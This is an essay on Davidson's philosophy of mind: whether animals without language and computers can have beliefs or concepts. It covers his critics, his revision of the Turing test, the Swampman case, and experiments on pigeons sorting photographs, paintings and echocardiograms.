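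In a harder version of the problem, a creature seems to need some beliefs before it can form the concept of belief, but by premise 2 it has no beliefs until it has the concept. Roskies raises a closely related difficulty, arguing that a creature must be able to believe things before it can believe things about its beliefs. Davidson's holism gives him an answer. He held that propositional attitudes come only as a "matched set", so neither the beliefs nor the concept need come first, just as two children become siblings at the same moment, when the second is born.

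The answer shows that premise 2 is consistent but gives no reason to believe it. The premise also makes learning hard to describe. Davidson said that a week-old infant is not rational but will probably become so, and on his view the child acquires beliefs, the concept of belief and language together. Parents see no moment when this happens, and Davidson allowed for borderline cases. But if a child can be halfway to having beliefs, we may wonder why a dog could not be permanently halfway.

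Glock, who valued Davidson's points about opacity and holism, found the argument from the concept of belief uncompelling in *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000).

### Lurz, Fellows and Beisecker

Robert Lurz attacked premise 3. Davidson had used opacity and holism to argue that we are not justified in attributing beliefs to a creature that does not speak. But we often attribute beliefs to such creatures by watching what they do. Lurz argued that if we can do this, an animal without language might be able to do the same with other animals. Even if all its attributions were unjustified, it could still compare its own beliefs with another's, because the comparison only requires it to attribute beliefs.

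In his 1998 dissertation, Lurz argued that a creature without language could have second-order beliefs, and he described a case in which he thought its behaviour would show that it did. He also examined experiments on primates and found no positive evidence that any actual animal has such beliefs.

Davidson could answer that the people who attribute beliefs to dogs all have language. Their practice shows that one can attribute a belief to a creature that doesn't speak, but not that such a creature could itself attribute beliefs. Still, Lurz had found a gap. Even if we need to hear a creature speak before we can say what it believes, it does not follow that the creature needs to speak, or understand speech, before it can think about what another creature believes.

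Fellows tried to close this gap. He thought Davidson's conclusion was right but his defence inadequate, and gave new arguments for both disputed premises. For premise 3, he argued that a creature with the concept of belief must be able to tell a change in its beliefs from a change in the world. In his coin example, Davidson believes there is a coin in his pocket, then finds the pocket empty. The coin may have fallen out since he last checked, in which case his earlier belief was true at the time, or it may never have been there and he was wrong all along. A creature that could not distinguish these possibilities would have no idea of being mistaken. Fellows argued that language lets us distinguish them because sentences keep roughly the same meaning over time. Someone who said in the morning "There is a coin in my pocket" can later compare what he said with the world and with what other people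 say.

This is a good account of how language helps. But Fellows needed to show that language is necessary, and a creature with a good memory might also compare how things were with how it took them to be. He would reply that a memory needs a stable content before anyone can compare it with anything, and that only training within a community of speakers provides one. That reply depends on a general theory of how thoughts get their content, which his short argument does not provide.

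Fellows argued for premise 2 by considering what it takes to have a concept. In a world where everything red is round and everything round is red, he argued, the concepts of red and round would still differ, because a red thing could have been square. So anyone who has the concept of a bone must know which possible things would be bones, as well as which actual things are. This requires reasoning about what would be true if something else were true. Following Frank Ramsey, Fellows described such reasoning as a procedure. To decide whether the dog would chew the object if it were a bone, we add to our beliefs the supposition that it is a bone, change as few of them as we can to keep the whole set consistent, and see whether it follows that the dog would chew it. Since beliefs are consistent when they can all be true together, Fellows concluded that a creature that reasons in this way has the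 concept of truth, and therefore the concept of belief.

The last step is doubtful. A logician uses the concept of truth to define consistency, but a person can keep her beliefs consistent without being able to define it, just as children put verbs in the right place before they have the concept of a verb. Fellows may have shown that believers must reason about possibilities, which is already a demanding condition, but he did not show that they must think about truth.

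David Beisecker, in *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002), was not persuaded by Fellows and found Davidson's own defence of the premises too compressed to be convincing. He also questioned the special importance both gave to the concept of belief. Couto cites him in discussing young vervet monkeys, which often give the wrong alarm call and appear to be corrected by older ones. This might show a simple awareness of error that does not require the concept of belief. Couto replies for Davidson that an observer cannot tell from the outcome whether the older monkeys recognise a mistake or merely change how the younger ones respond. In *Animal belief* (2000), a later version of his paper, Fellows maintains that denying beliefs to animals has no moral implications.

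### Roskies's three readings

Roskies argued that Davidson's critics and defenders had not settled what the concept of belief is. She distinguished three readings of the phrase "the concept of belief" and applied each to both disputed premises.

On the robust reading, a creature has the concept of belief if it can attribute to others a view of the world that may be false, and can recognise the circumstances that would mislead them. Psychologists test for this with false-belief tasks, and most think children cannot pass them until about the age of four. But children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they believe it. Premise 2 is then false. Some psychologists think that the usual tasks are too hard and that infants grasp false belief before they can talk. If they are right, premise 3 is false instead. Roskies admitted that the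 infants might have something less than the full concept, in which case they would not be a counterexample to premise 3. But the argument would still fail, because the two-year-olds would be a counterexample to premise 2.

On the deflationary reading, the concept of belief is just an understanding that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies thought this was closest to what Davidson meant, since he tied belief to surprise and objective truth. But she argued that this reading makes premise 3 false, and cited an experiment that Karen Wynn published in 1992. Wynn showed infants as young as five months a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with another toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if they saw only one toy than if they saw two. Roskies took this as a sign that they were surprised, more than a year before they could be expected to talk.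 She added that researchers using similar methods have found the same reaction in monkeys and other primates. In her view, an infant need only form an image of the toys behind the screen, compare that image with what it sees and trust its eyes over the image.

On the third, intermediate reading, a creature has the concept of belief if it can attribute mental states to itself and others, even if it cannot pass a false-belief task. If these can be any states that represent the world, Roskies thought premise 3 was false, because subordinate primates avoid food that a dominant animal can see, which suggests that they keep track of what the other animal sees. Alternatively, the creature might have to attribute beliefs in particular, as states that explain what others do. Roskies found no compelling evidence that animals other than humans do this, and granted that it might require language, but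 she thought some experiments with fifteen-month-old infants suggested otherwise. She also thought Davidson had given no reason why a creature must be able to attribute beliefs in this way in order to have them.

Roskies concluded that the argument seems convincing because readers change the meaning of "concept of belief" partway through. If the phrase means the deflationary concept in premise 2 and the robust one in premise 3, both premises look true, but the conclusion does not follow. If it means the same thing throughout, the conclusion follows, but at least one premise is false or inadequately supported.

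Her charge of equivocation is persuasive, but her evidence against premise 3 conflicts with Carruthers's objection to premise 2. If Carruthers is right, a mechanism that compares contents could make the infants look longer even if they had no concept of belief, so their looking would not be evidence that creatures without language have the concept. If Davidson is right that surprise involves thinking that one was wrong, the length of their looking does not show that the infants were surprised in that sense. Wynn's experiment does not refute premise 3 in either case, although Carruthers's account would still remove Davidson's main reason for premise 2.

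### What Davidson could reply

Couto proposes to defend Davidson by reading him as a sceptic, who held that we can never confirm that a creature without language thinks, but not that it does not think. This weaker claim fits his admission that his argument has gaps, but it is harder to reconcile with his statement in *Rational Animals* that we can go on explaining what speechless creatures do by attributing beliefs to them, while recognising that they do not have any. The sceptical reading would also leave him open to another objection from Roskies. A rash is evidence of Lyme disease, although either can occur without the other. In the same way, sensible and predictable behaviour could be evidence of belief without proving it. A sceptic would have to explain why it is not evidence.

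A stronger reply would accept the deflationary reading in both premises and dispute what the evidence from infants shows. An alarm can store an image of an empty room, compare it with what its camera picks up and go off when the two differ. It gives the incoming image priority over the stored one, as Roskies says the infant does. But nobody supposes the alarm understands that the world may differ from how it takes the world to be. Infants are far more like us than the alarm is and may well understand this, but understanding it takes more than comparing two images. This reply also deals with the case of two-year-olds, since a child who looks under the bed and says "I thought it was there" has the idea of error, however she does on a false-belief task.

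Davidson would still have to explain why belief requires the idea of error, and another of Fellows's examples suggests how he might. Somebody leaves a bone-shaped piece of plastic on the lawn. Fellows takes it for a bone, inspects it and finds that he was wrong. His dog runs up, bites it, drops it and goes away. We say that the dog made a mistake too, because we know it is not a bone. But the dog may only have treated the plastic first as something to bite and then as something to leave. If nothing the dog could do would show that it took its first response to be incorrect, then perhaps only we have the standard by which that response was a mistake. Davidson could say that a belief is a state that is true or false by a standard the believer grasps, and that the dog has no such state.

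Davidson's critics can reply that things often fail by standards they do not grasp. A heart can fail to do what hearts are for, and a dog's state might be false in a similar way. It is not obvious who is right, but the disagreement is better framed as being about whether a creature must understand a standard to be wrong by it than as being about surprise.

None of this supports premise 3. Even if every believer must have the idea of error, Davidson had shown only that conversation is one way to have it. Premise 2 also doesn't limit belief to animals. At the start of *Rational Animals*, he asked what makes an animal "or anything else, if one wants" rational, and he left open whether only their origin prevents computers from being rational.

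## What Davidson said a computer would need, 1973–1990

Davidson saw no reason why an artefact could not reason, make decisions, and have beliefs and desires. A person is a physical object that works according to physical laws, he argued in *Representation and Interpretation* (1990), so people could in principle design and build an object that nobody could distinguish from a natural person. Engineers might never manage to build one, perhaps because only organic materials can work as fast as a brain in so small a space, but Davidson thought such obstacles had no philosophical interest. He wanted to know how much like a person an artefact would have to be to think.

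Davidson had already imagined an artificial man, called Art, in *The Material Mind* (1973). Art's makers synthesise him from a few dollars' worth of water and other common materials. He matches human beings in every known physical detail and behaves as they do. His makers can explain each of his movements in physical terms, but Davidson argued that this would not tell them whether he was angry or what he believed. To find out, they would have to stop thinking of him as a machine they had built and judge him as they would a man. Davidson then thought it important that Art was also like a man on the inside, and said that any important internal difference might make us hesitate. By 1990 he cared less about what an object contained and more about its history.

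### What a thinker could do without

Davidson imagined taking features away from a person and asked whether what remained would still think, then asked what we would have to add to a computer for it to think. He began with origin, saying that if he discovered his best friend had hatched from an egg, he would probably still believe the friend could think. Some people would refuse to call an artefact a person, but Davidson regarded this as a question about words. He pointed out that many people believe God designed everything, which would make us all artefacts, yet still regard their neighbours as persons.

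Davidson also thought that the material did not matter, and that even reconstituted orange juice would do if it could work as our own materials do. If he learned that the philosopher Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips, he would not change his opinion of Dennett's intelligence or feelings.

Davidson found size and shape harder to dismiss, because an object's appearance could prevent it from communicating its beliefs, feelings and intentions, and he held that "what we could not interpret is not thought." In *Turing's Test* (1990), he concluded that an artefact thinks only if a human interpreter can understand it, and that a thinking artefact must therefore physically resemble a person in important ways. He did not require the same sense organs, since blind people perceive the same things as sighted people, and he allowed that creatures can express emotions in many ways. But someone who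 doubts that all thoughts are open to observers will see even less reason to think they must be open to human observers. A creature with very different senses might have thoughts that only others of its kind could interpret.

Davidson refused to take away only one feature of a thinking thing, its history. It must be able to learn, and it must already have learned a great deal. He held that nobody can have a thought about stars, squid or sawdust unless the thought somehow traces back to the right things. An artefact can meet this condition, but only by learning from its own interactions with the world.

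### Chess and the flight timetable

By 1990 computers could play chess, but Davidson thought we speak metaphorically when we say so. To play chess, one must want to win, or at least understand what winning is. Understanding this requires some idea of what it is to win at other things, which requires an idea of rules and of activities people pursue for their own sake. Each move must also be intentional. A player moves her bishop because she wants some result and believes the move may produce it.

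A chess computer may in some sense aim to win, but Davidson doubted that this aim was a desire. Ordinary desires compete with one another, change with experience and grow stale after repeated frustration. A woman who wants to win may also want to go to bed, or to let her nephew win for once. If a computer aims only to win, that aim has nothing to compete with. Davidson had applied the same holism to the dog, and it implies that playing better chess would not bring a computer any closer to wanting to win.

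He made the same point about belief with an airline timetable. A traveller asks a computer about Alitalia's flight from Turin to London and learns that it leaves at 8:30 on Tuesday mornings. Davidson denied that the computer knows this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day. He distinguished between the information a system represents and the information it has. A printed timetable also represents the departure time, but nobody thinks the paper knows it. According to Davidson, we can't interpret a computer as having information, ends or strategies until it contains much of the basic information that people have.

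Davidson thought it would be easy to add the facts about Turin and Tuesdays to the computer's memory, and possible in principle to add anything else it needed. But meeting the condition cannot depend only on how much information the computer stores. If an engineer adds the sentence "Turin is a city in Italy", we can still ask whether the computer knows what a city is, and if she adds a definition of "city", we can ask the same about the words in the definition.

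The engineer could not settle the question by studying the program either. A program specifies which symbols the computer will produce in response to which others, based only on their form, without specifying what any of them stand for. Davidson inferred that someone could know the whole program without knowing what the computer thinks, or whether it thinks. He did not infer that a computer running a program cannot mean anything.

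To show how this is possible, Davidson imagined counting sheep to get to sleep. Every now and then a goat slips in among the sheep, but he is too drowsy to remember the words "sheep" and "goat". He can still identify each animal by its number, and can list the goats as animals 3, 9, 10 and 11. But the list doesn't help him classify the next animal or state a generalisation such as "goats have horns". Similarly, an engineer might be able to describe every state of a thinking computer, including its beliefs, in a vocabulary that gives her no general way to tell the beliefs from the other states.

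In Davidson's view, she would have to assume, as the radical interpreter does, that beliefs largely make sense by her own standards in order to identify them. She can understand a program without assuming this. Davidson concluded that the only way to find out whether a device has beliefs is to try to interpret its behaviour as we interpret a person's.

### Davidson's changes to Turing's test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that seems to do this. In Davidson's simplified version, an interrogator types questions to a hidden woman and a hidden computer and reads their typed answers. The woman tries to help him identify her, while the computer runs a program designed to deceive him. The computer's score is the percentage of trials in which he takes it for the woman. Turing predicted that by the year 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling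 an average interrogator for five minutes. Davidson thought this was probably right, but he pointed out that anything could be given the test, and that even a pebble that gave no answers might do quite well if the interrogator took it for an especially truculent woman.

Davidson defended Turing against the charge of behaviourism. Turing required only that the evidence for thought be available to other people, and we have no other kind of evidence about anyone else's mind. Davidson also sympathised with Turing's wish to hide irrelevant features, such as the lack of a voice. But he objected that Turing had hidden too much, and he changed the test in several steps to show what was missing.

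Davidson first replaced the woman with a person of either sex. He then removed the human competitor, because the result depended too much on tricks and on how clever the competitor was, and because an object might think even if anyone could easily tell it from a person. The interrogator now questions a single object and has to decide whether it thinks. In ordinary life we can usually tell that someone thinks without knowing any of her thoughts, just by seeing that she is human. Here the interrogator has only words on a screen, so he can't tell that the object means something by them unless he can tell what it means.

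Davidson agreed that answers in good English that fit the questions and show knowledge of the world could not be an accident, and that thought must be responsible for them. But the thought might belong to a person who was reading the questions and typing the replies, so in his next version Davidson had the interrogator learn that nobody was doing this.

The programmer, however, knows what dogs are and what barking is, and may have written rules that connect the word "dog" with the word "bark", so that the computer answers "Yes" when asked whether dogs bark. The interrogator is right to read the answer as English, but the meaning may be the programmer's, just as the meaning of a letter is the writer's, not the paper's. The heat-seeking missile was a similar case, since the beliefs and desires that explained its flight belonged to its designers. Cansu Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*,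 argues that language models do not overcome Davidson's objections either.

The interrogator needs to find out how the object's words are connected with things. Asking more questions would not help much, because he would only get more words. Davidson therefore put the object in view, so that the interrogator could watch it interact with the world. If it produces the words "There's a dog" when a dog comes in, and stops when the dog leaves, he can begin to work out what it means by "dog", as the radical interpreter did with "Gavagai". The object's body matters because the object has to respond to many of the same things that the interrogator notices, and he has to be able to see or otherwise learn that it does. Davidson denied that there was the fairly sharp line Turing had hoped to draw between people's physical and intellectual capacities.

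Even watching the object for an afternoon might not be enough. Suppose that, as far as the interrogator can tell, it uses all its words as he does. He could assume that a person had learned to call dogs "dogs" by coming across dogs. But an engineer may have given a computer sensors and a program that makes it respond "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. The interrogator can't assume that the object learned anything, so he has to observe it long enough to see some of its history.

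### Dogs, cogs and Swampman

Davidson used an imaginary animal, the cog, to explain why the history matters. A cog looks exactly like a dog but is not one. A man who has met cogs but has never seen or heard of dogs uses the word "dog" for them. One day he sees a real dog and says "That's a dog." He would say this whenever an ordinary English speaker would, but Davidson held that he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs.

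The argument comes from Hilary Putnam, who in 1975 imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where another substance looks and behaves just like water. When a woman there says "water", she refers to that substance, while her physical double on Earth refers to water. Putnam concluded that what people mean does not depend only on what is in their heads. The general view, called externalism, holds that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's causal history with the world.

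The man who has met only cogs means something by "dog", though not what we mean. The computer with built-in sensors has had no experience of dogs or cogs. Davidson concluded that it could not mean dog by the word, and that there was no reason to think it meant anything by it.

Davidson gave a fuller reason in *Externalisms* (2001). When a child first learns a word by having things pointed out to her, the word must, for her, apply to those things, even if her teacher has mixed up real cows and fakes. She can make mistakes only later. Learning therefore sets a standard that her later uses of the word can meet or fail to meet. If an engineer has simply installed the response, and the computer produces "dog" for both dogs and cogs, nothing in the computer's own past makes either response wrong. At most, the responses fail to do what the engineer wanted. But Davidson did not think training was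 enough. The learner must also come to understand that error is possible, and a machine might learn to cope with all sorts of situations without understanding this.

Davidson had described a more extreme case in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp near him, reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp and seems to recognise Davidson's friends and return their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation. Nobody can tell the difference. Yet Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and that it means nothing by its sounds and has no thoughts.

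Davidson explained in a footnote that Swampman's strange origin was not the problem. An object created by accident or by design could think, and Swampman only needed time to acquire a history. Ruth Millikan, in *On Swampkinds* (1996), was more concerned with Swampman's lack of an evolutionary history. Swampman could never acquire one, but it could acquire the history Davidson required, and so could a computer if it could learn.

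Many philosophers find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. Jerry Fodor replied that Swampman thinks what Davidson thinks because it has the same dispositions. In Fodor's view, Swampman means water by "water" because water would cause it to use the word, even if no water has done so yet.

It is also hard to see how Davidson's own interpreter could reach his conclusion. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* observes that we work out what a speaker means now partly from how he uses his words later. An interpreter who followed Swampman for a year would find it using "water" for water throughout, and would have no reason to think the word began to have meaning only after the first day. Lepore and Ludwig had noticed a conflict between Swampman and radical interpretation. *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* argues that the conflict goes deeper than they thought,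 because the story brings out an incompatibility between two accounts of meaning that Davidson himself had proposed.

*Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* suggests that history and dispositions both count. On this view, a speaker's history can override his dispositions, which is why the man who learned his word from cogs is wrong about the dog. Swampman has no history to override his dispositions, so he can mean water from the start. This view agrees with common sense about both cases and would also relax Davidson's conditions for computers.

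A computer whose sensors and program reliably connected "dog" with dogs would have some claim to mean dog as soon as it was switched on, provided that it met the other conditions. Davidson could still object that the connection was the engineer's work, but he could not make that objection about Swampman, whom nobody designed.

### Kuczynski's objection

John-Michael Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepted that some thoughts require a causal history but denied that thinking in general does. He agreed with Davidson that giving the right responses is not enough to make a machine a thinker. His example was Robo-John, who came together by chance in a sandstorm and behaves exactly like an ordinary man named John. John refers to Plato when he says "Plato was wise", but Robo-John cannot, because nothing connects him with Plato. In Kuczynski's view, this limits what Robo-John can think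 about but does not show that he cannot think.

Kuczynski compared him to someone dreaming of goblins, who is thinking even though no goblin has ever affected her. He also imagined a brain in a vat that receives the same signals as a normal person's brain, but from different sources. He argued that this brain could not think about Socrates but could think that a four-legged creature is moving about, because having the concept of a leg only requires knowing what legs do. It would also be as good at mathematics as its normal twin. Kuczynski held that a disembodied twin of Einstein's brain would surely not be stupid. If Davidson insisted that such a brain grasped no propositions, Kuczynski would conclude that intelligence does not consist in handling propositions.

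The dream is a weak example because someone who dreams of goblins has seen faces, hands and small people, and Davidson required causal contact with the objects of thought only in the most basic cases. The leg example is also less simple than it looks. To know what legs do, the brain would need concepts of walking, weight and the ground, and Davidson would ask where it got them. He denied that the brain would have this knowledge, while Kuczynski found it obvious that it would.

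Mathematics is a more serious difficulty, because numbers do not cause anyone's thoughts about them. Davidson could say that people learn to count sheep and stones before they prove theorems. This may be how people come to understand numbers, but it does not show that this is the only way anything could understand them.

The suggestion about Einstein's twin matters less. Davidson used "rationality" for whatever involves propositional thought, so he could agree that the brain was clever in some sense and still deny that it had beliefs. Kuczynski pointed out that the brain differs in kind from a rock or a cactus, but so does a pigeon, which on Davidson's view has no beliefs.

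His objection also leaves most of Davidson's criticism of Turing unanswered. Even if a computer could think without a history, an interrogator who saw only typed English could not tell whether the words expressed the computer's thoughts or the programmer's.

### The conditions

Taken together with his essays on animals, Davidson's work up to 1990 requires the following of a computer that has beliefs:

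- It has many connected beliefs and desires, which largely make sense by our standards.
- It perceives and responds to many of the things that people do.
- It has learned from its own dealings with such things.
- It communicates in language, and a human interpreter could work out what it means.
- It has the idea of error.

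## Discriminating things and classifying them under a concept, 1995–2001

In *The Problem of Objectivity*, Davidson argued that a machine could do a great deal without having the idea of error. He imagined designing a robot to survive on its own in hostile country, among competitors and enemies, with only the energy it could collect. It would move about, handle objects, defend itself and learn, so it would have to make many distinctions among the things its sensors detected. Davidson held that none of this amounts to thought. If the robot walks into a bog, its designers can call this a mistake because they built it to stay out of bogs. But the purpose was theirs, and nothing in the description gives us reason to think the robot has any idea of a difference between how things seem and how they are.

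Davidson thought that much of what animals do requires only the ability to discriminate between things. An animal can learn a complicated routine by learning how to act, without learning that anything is the case. He agreed with Kant that it is surprising that thought exists, since it seems we could get by at least as well without it.

*What Thought Requires* (2001) uses the example of a fly. Behind its wings, a fly has two small organs called halteres, which beat in the opposite phase to the wings and work as gyroscopes. Biologists had recently found signs that the fly's eyes connect directly to the halteres, which then control the wing muscles, and this helps the fly dodge a swatter. An engineer who built a mechanical fly might say that it calculated the forces on its wings. Davidson did not object to the word "calculated", but he denied that the machine would be thinking, and he asked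 what would turn such calculation into thought. He still thought that people could in principle build a machine that thinks, so he could not explain the fly's lack of thought by saying that it is only a machine.

### Responding to things as members of a class

A hummingbird feeds at flowers in a certain range of colours, and these flowers contain the food that keeps it alive. Evolution can explain why the bird picks them out without reference to anything the bird thinks about flowers. Davidson used this example to separate two abilities that people often describe in the same words. A creature responds to the members of a class if it behaves differently when it meets them than when it meets other things. It responds to them "as members of that class" if it takes each of them to belong to the class. Only the second ability involves a concept in Davidson's sense, because only the second involves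 a judgment, which can be wrong.

Davidson's opacity test separates discriminating things from classifying them under a concept. If the red flowers in a meadow are exactly the ones with the most nectar, a bird that responds to the red flowers also responds to those with the most nectar. But if the bird classifies the flowers under a concept, we can ask whether it is classifying them as red or as having the most nectar.

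Davidson gave a practical reason for refusing to call the ability to discriminate things a concept. If that ability were a concept, an earthworm would have the concepts of dry and moist because it responds differently to dry and moist soil, and tomato plants and sunflowers would have the concepts of day and night. He called this usage a "terminological mistake" because it hides the difference between discriminating things and classifying them under a concept, which we need to recognize.

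A horse is a harder case than a worm because it can tell men from other animals, which might suggest that it has a concept of a man, though a poorer one than ours. Davidson replied that we would not credit anyone with the concept of a man unless they knew, for example, that fathers are men and that every man has a mother. He added that he could easily learn to pick out planets in the night sky, as lights smaller than the moon that do not twinkle, without having a clear idea of what a planet is.

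The planet example shows that we cannot tell which concept a creature is using from the things it picks out. A person who learned to pick out planets in this way would still judge that a certain light was steady, so he would be using some concept, though not that of a planet. The horse might likewise have a concept of its own, for which we have no word. Davidson's holism makes this less likely, but it does not settle how many connected beliefs are enough. He still needed a reason to think that the horse might have no concept at all, and he looked for it in what counts as a mistake.

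### Two standards for a mistake

Davidson denied that an earthworm that eats poison has mistaken it for food. The poison is a stimulus that causes the worm to eat, and the worm does what nature has programmed it to do. In *The Problem of Objectivity*, he therefore reserved the word "concept" for creatures whose mistakes can be mistakes from their own point of view, and not only from an observer's.

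Learning alone does not provide that point of view. If the worm survived and avoided the same food afterwards, its behaviour would have improved by our standard, but it need not have thought that it had been wrong. Davidson said much the same about a creature that builds a "map" of its surroundings. A rat may find its way through a maze by using some record in its brain of where the walls are. If an experimenter moves a wall, the record no longer fits the maze and the rat bumps its nose. The rat could correct the record without having the idea that it was a record of anything or that it could be wrong.

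One can object that some standards come from neither the observer nor the creature. Eating poison defeats the purpose of feeding, just as a heart can fail to do what hearts are for. Davidson could grant this and still deny that the worm judged anything, since nobody thinks a failing heart has a false belief.

### The octopus and the letter V

Experimenters can train an octopus to react one way to the letter V and another way to the letter W. If it later reacts to a V as they trained it to react to a W, they will say that it made an error, and it may lose a tasty reward. Davidson asked what entitles us to say that the octopus went wrong by any standard except ours.

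Davidson took the problem from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein described a pupil who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil says that he went on in the same way. Everything he wrote before 1000 fits the rule "add two", but also the rule "add two up to 1000 and four after that". Whatever he writes next will fit some rule. Davidson had read the book in the 1950s, but he seldom cited Wittgenstein until late in his career. *Davidson and Wittgenstein* counts thirteen citations in the forty years to 1989 and forty-two between 1990 and 2000.

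The octopus is in the same position as the pupil, except that it cannot protest. Its correct responses in training fit the rule "treat Vs one way and Ws the other", but they also fit "treat Vs one way and Ws the other, but in dim light treat both as Ws". If the light was dim on the day of the supposed error, the octopus broke the first rule and kept the second. Whatever it does, we can find a rule that it kept, so its behaviour does not show which concept it has. Davidson went further and concluded that if nothing the octopus did would count as breaking its own rule, we have no reason to suppose that it has a rule or any concept at all.

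A biologist might reply that some rules are much more natural for an animal than others. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) reports that pigeons can learn to sort pictures that an experimenter has divided at random, but far more slowly than pictures divided by how they look. With enough tests, we could find out which similarities matter to an octopus and discard the rule about dim light. Davidson accepted that every creature groups some things together by nature, but he thought such tests would only describe the octopus's disposition more accurately. Suppose they show that it responds to the number of points at the bottom of a figure. If it then treats a V with a smudge beside it as a W, it is doing just what an animal with this disposition would do. Davidson made the same point about cows in *Externalisms*. A thoughtless disposition is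 enough to tell cows from other things, and another is enough to treat cows and fake cows alike, but it is hard to explain how someone can *think* that a fake cow is a cow.

Adding more animals with the same disposition does not turn the disposition into a concept. All the sunflowers in a field turn to face the sun, but they are not following a rule, and one that turned the other way would not have misapplied a concept. Punishing the odd one out would not be enough either. Davidson observed that fear of punishment could teach him that other people disliked what he did, but could not by itself give him the idea that it was wrong in any further way.

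If this argument proves anything about the octopus from its behaviour alone, it proves the same about people. A person's past uses of the word "cow" also fit endlessly many rules, and Wittgenstein had people in mind. Davidson answered that a creature with a concept must be able to recognise its own errors. But an observer learns of this recognition from further behaviour, such as saying "No, that's a fake", which also fits many rules. So Davidson still had to explain how a person's corrections differ from an octopus's second response to the same letter. He did not think any natural-scientific account of the stimuli reaching an isolated creature could explain this difference.

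### What pigeons do with photographs

Psychologists had already drawn the opposite conclusion from experiments like those on the octopus. Herrnstein and Loveland, whose pigeons sorted photographs by whether a person appeared in them, wrote in 1964 that "an animal readily forms a broad and complex concept" when its situation requires one. A larger experiment from the same laboratory shows exactly what the birds did.

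In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) divided eleven pigeons among three tasks. Some had to pick out photographs showing all or part of a tree, others photographs showing water, and others photographs of a particular woman. Each task used between 1,600 and 1,840 pictures, half of which contained the target. The trees could be near or far, whole or partly hidden, and in any season. The water ranged from the Atlantic seen from the air to obscure puddles. The woman was photographed from time to time over about a year.

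In each daily session a pigeon saw eighty slides, one at a time, for about thirty seconds each. Pecking a key earned food, at irregular intervals, only if the slide showed the target. After about 75 sessions, the experimenters ran ten sessions in which every picture was new. They measured how often a bird pecked faster at a picture with the target than at one without it, counting only pecks made before any food arrived. A bird that could not tell the pictures apart would score 0.5, and one that never confused them would score 1. The typical score was about 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman, much the same as in training.

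The birds were clearly not just remembering pictures. Pigeons also don't seem to simply learn which backgrounds go with people. In *Pigeon nidopallium caudolaterale, entopallium, and mesopallium ventrolaterale neural responses during categorisation*, Anderson, Parra and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment in which researchers pasted people into familiar photographs that had contained none. The pigeons treated the altered photographs as pictures of people.

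It does not follow that the pigeons took anything to be a tree. The photographer, sometimes with a colleague's help, had decided which pictures counted. She and her colleagues left shrubs out of the tree pictures to avoid deciding whether a shrub is a tree. They counted snow and ice as water only if some liquid was visible. A bird that pecked quickly at a picture of a frozen pond therefore scored an error, but the experimenters had drawn the line between ice and water, and nothing in the bird's training explained it. The bird might have been responding, without error, to things that look like ponds.

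Herrnstein and his colleagues also found that different pigeons doing the same task tended to find the same pictures hard, especially among those without the target. This suggests that the birds shared a way of sorting that mostly matched the photographer's but sometimes differed from it, rather than making random errors. Where it differed, the birds were like Davidson's sunflowers, in that they shared a disposition but had no apparent standard of their own that they had failed to meet.

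In *Pigeons' discrimination of paintings by Monet and Picasso*, Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita (1995) showed pigeons ten paintings by each artist, rewarding half of the birds for pecking at the Monets and half for pecking at the Picassos. The birds needed between 6 and 22 rounds of training before they made at least 90 per cent of their pecks at the right artist's paintings. They still succeeded when the experimenters removed the colour or blurred the outlines, but did less well when the pictures were upside down. They could also sort paintings by both artists that they had not seen before, and birds that had learned to peck at Monet tended to prefer Cézanne to Braque.

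These results are consistent with the pigeons recognising Impressionism, but also with a much simpler process. In *Learning an Artist's Style*, Vokey and Tangen gave the same training pictures to a computer program. It reduced samples of each painting to a small number of overall patterns of light and colour, and weighted the patterns so that their total fell on one side for Monet and on the other for Picasso. With only about eight patterns, the program reproduced the pigeons' main results, including their responses to Cézanne and Braque. Few people would say that a program adding up eight weighted numbers is judging that Monet painted something.

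The program shows that successful sorting does not require judgment, but it does not show that the pigeons made no judgments. People may recognise a Monet at a glance from similar patterns, even though they have the concept of a painter. Anderson and her colleagues recorded from neurons in twelve pigeons sorting Monets and Picassos. Activity in one brain area varied mainly with which paintings brought food, while activity in two others varied mainly with how the paintings looked. These recordings also leave the question open, because a creature would need to register looks and rewards whether or not it made judgments.

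### A rule that the trainers did not intend

A more recent experiment shows how easily two rules can fit the same training. Orr, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*, trained four pigeons to sort ultrasound videos of human hearts. A healthy heart contracts strongly with each beat, while the abnormal hearts in the videos moved much less. A computer program laid a red patch over the chamber that matters most for the diagnosis, so the patch grew and shrank as the heart beat. After 42 to 90 daily sessions, each bird chose correctly at least 70 per cent of the time for each kind of heart, and all four did better than chance on new videos.

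The experimenters then showed the pigeons familiar videos without the red patch. The birds usually chose the "normal" button, whatever the heart was doing. When the experimenters tried to wean them off the patch by gradually fading it, no bird succeeded once it was gone.

One rule that would fit all this is to choose "abnormal" for a red patch that barely moves and "normal" for anything else. Throughout training, this rule and the trainers' rule about hearts gave the same answers. The later tests let us reject the trainers' rule as a description of what the birds had learned. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think pigeons probably rely on a few visual features to solve most complex picture tasks. Better tests can give us a more accurate description of a disposition, but they do not show whether the pigeons took the patch to be anything.

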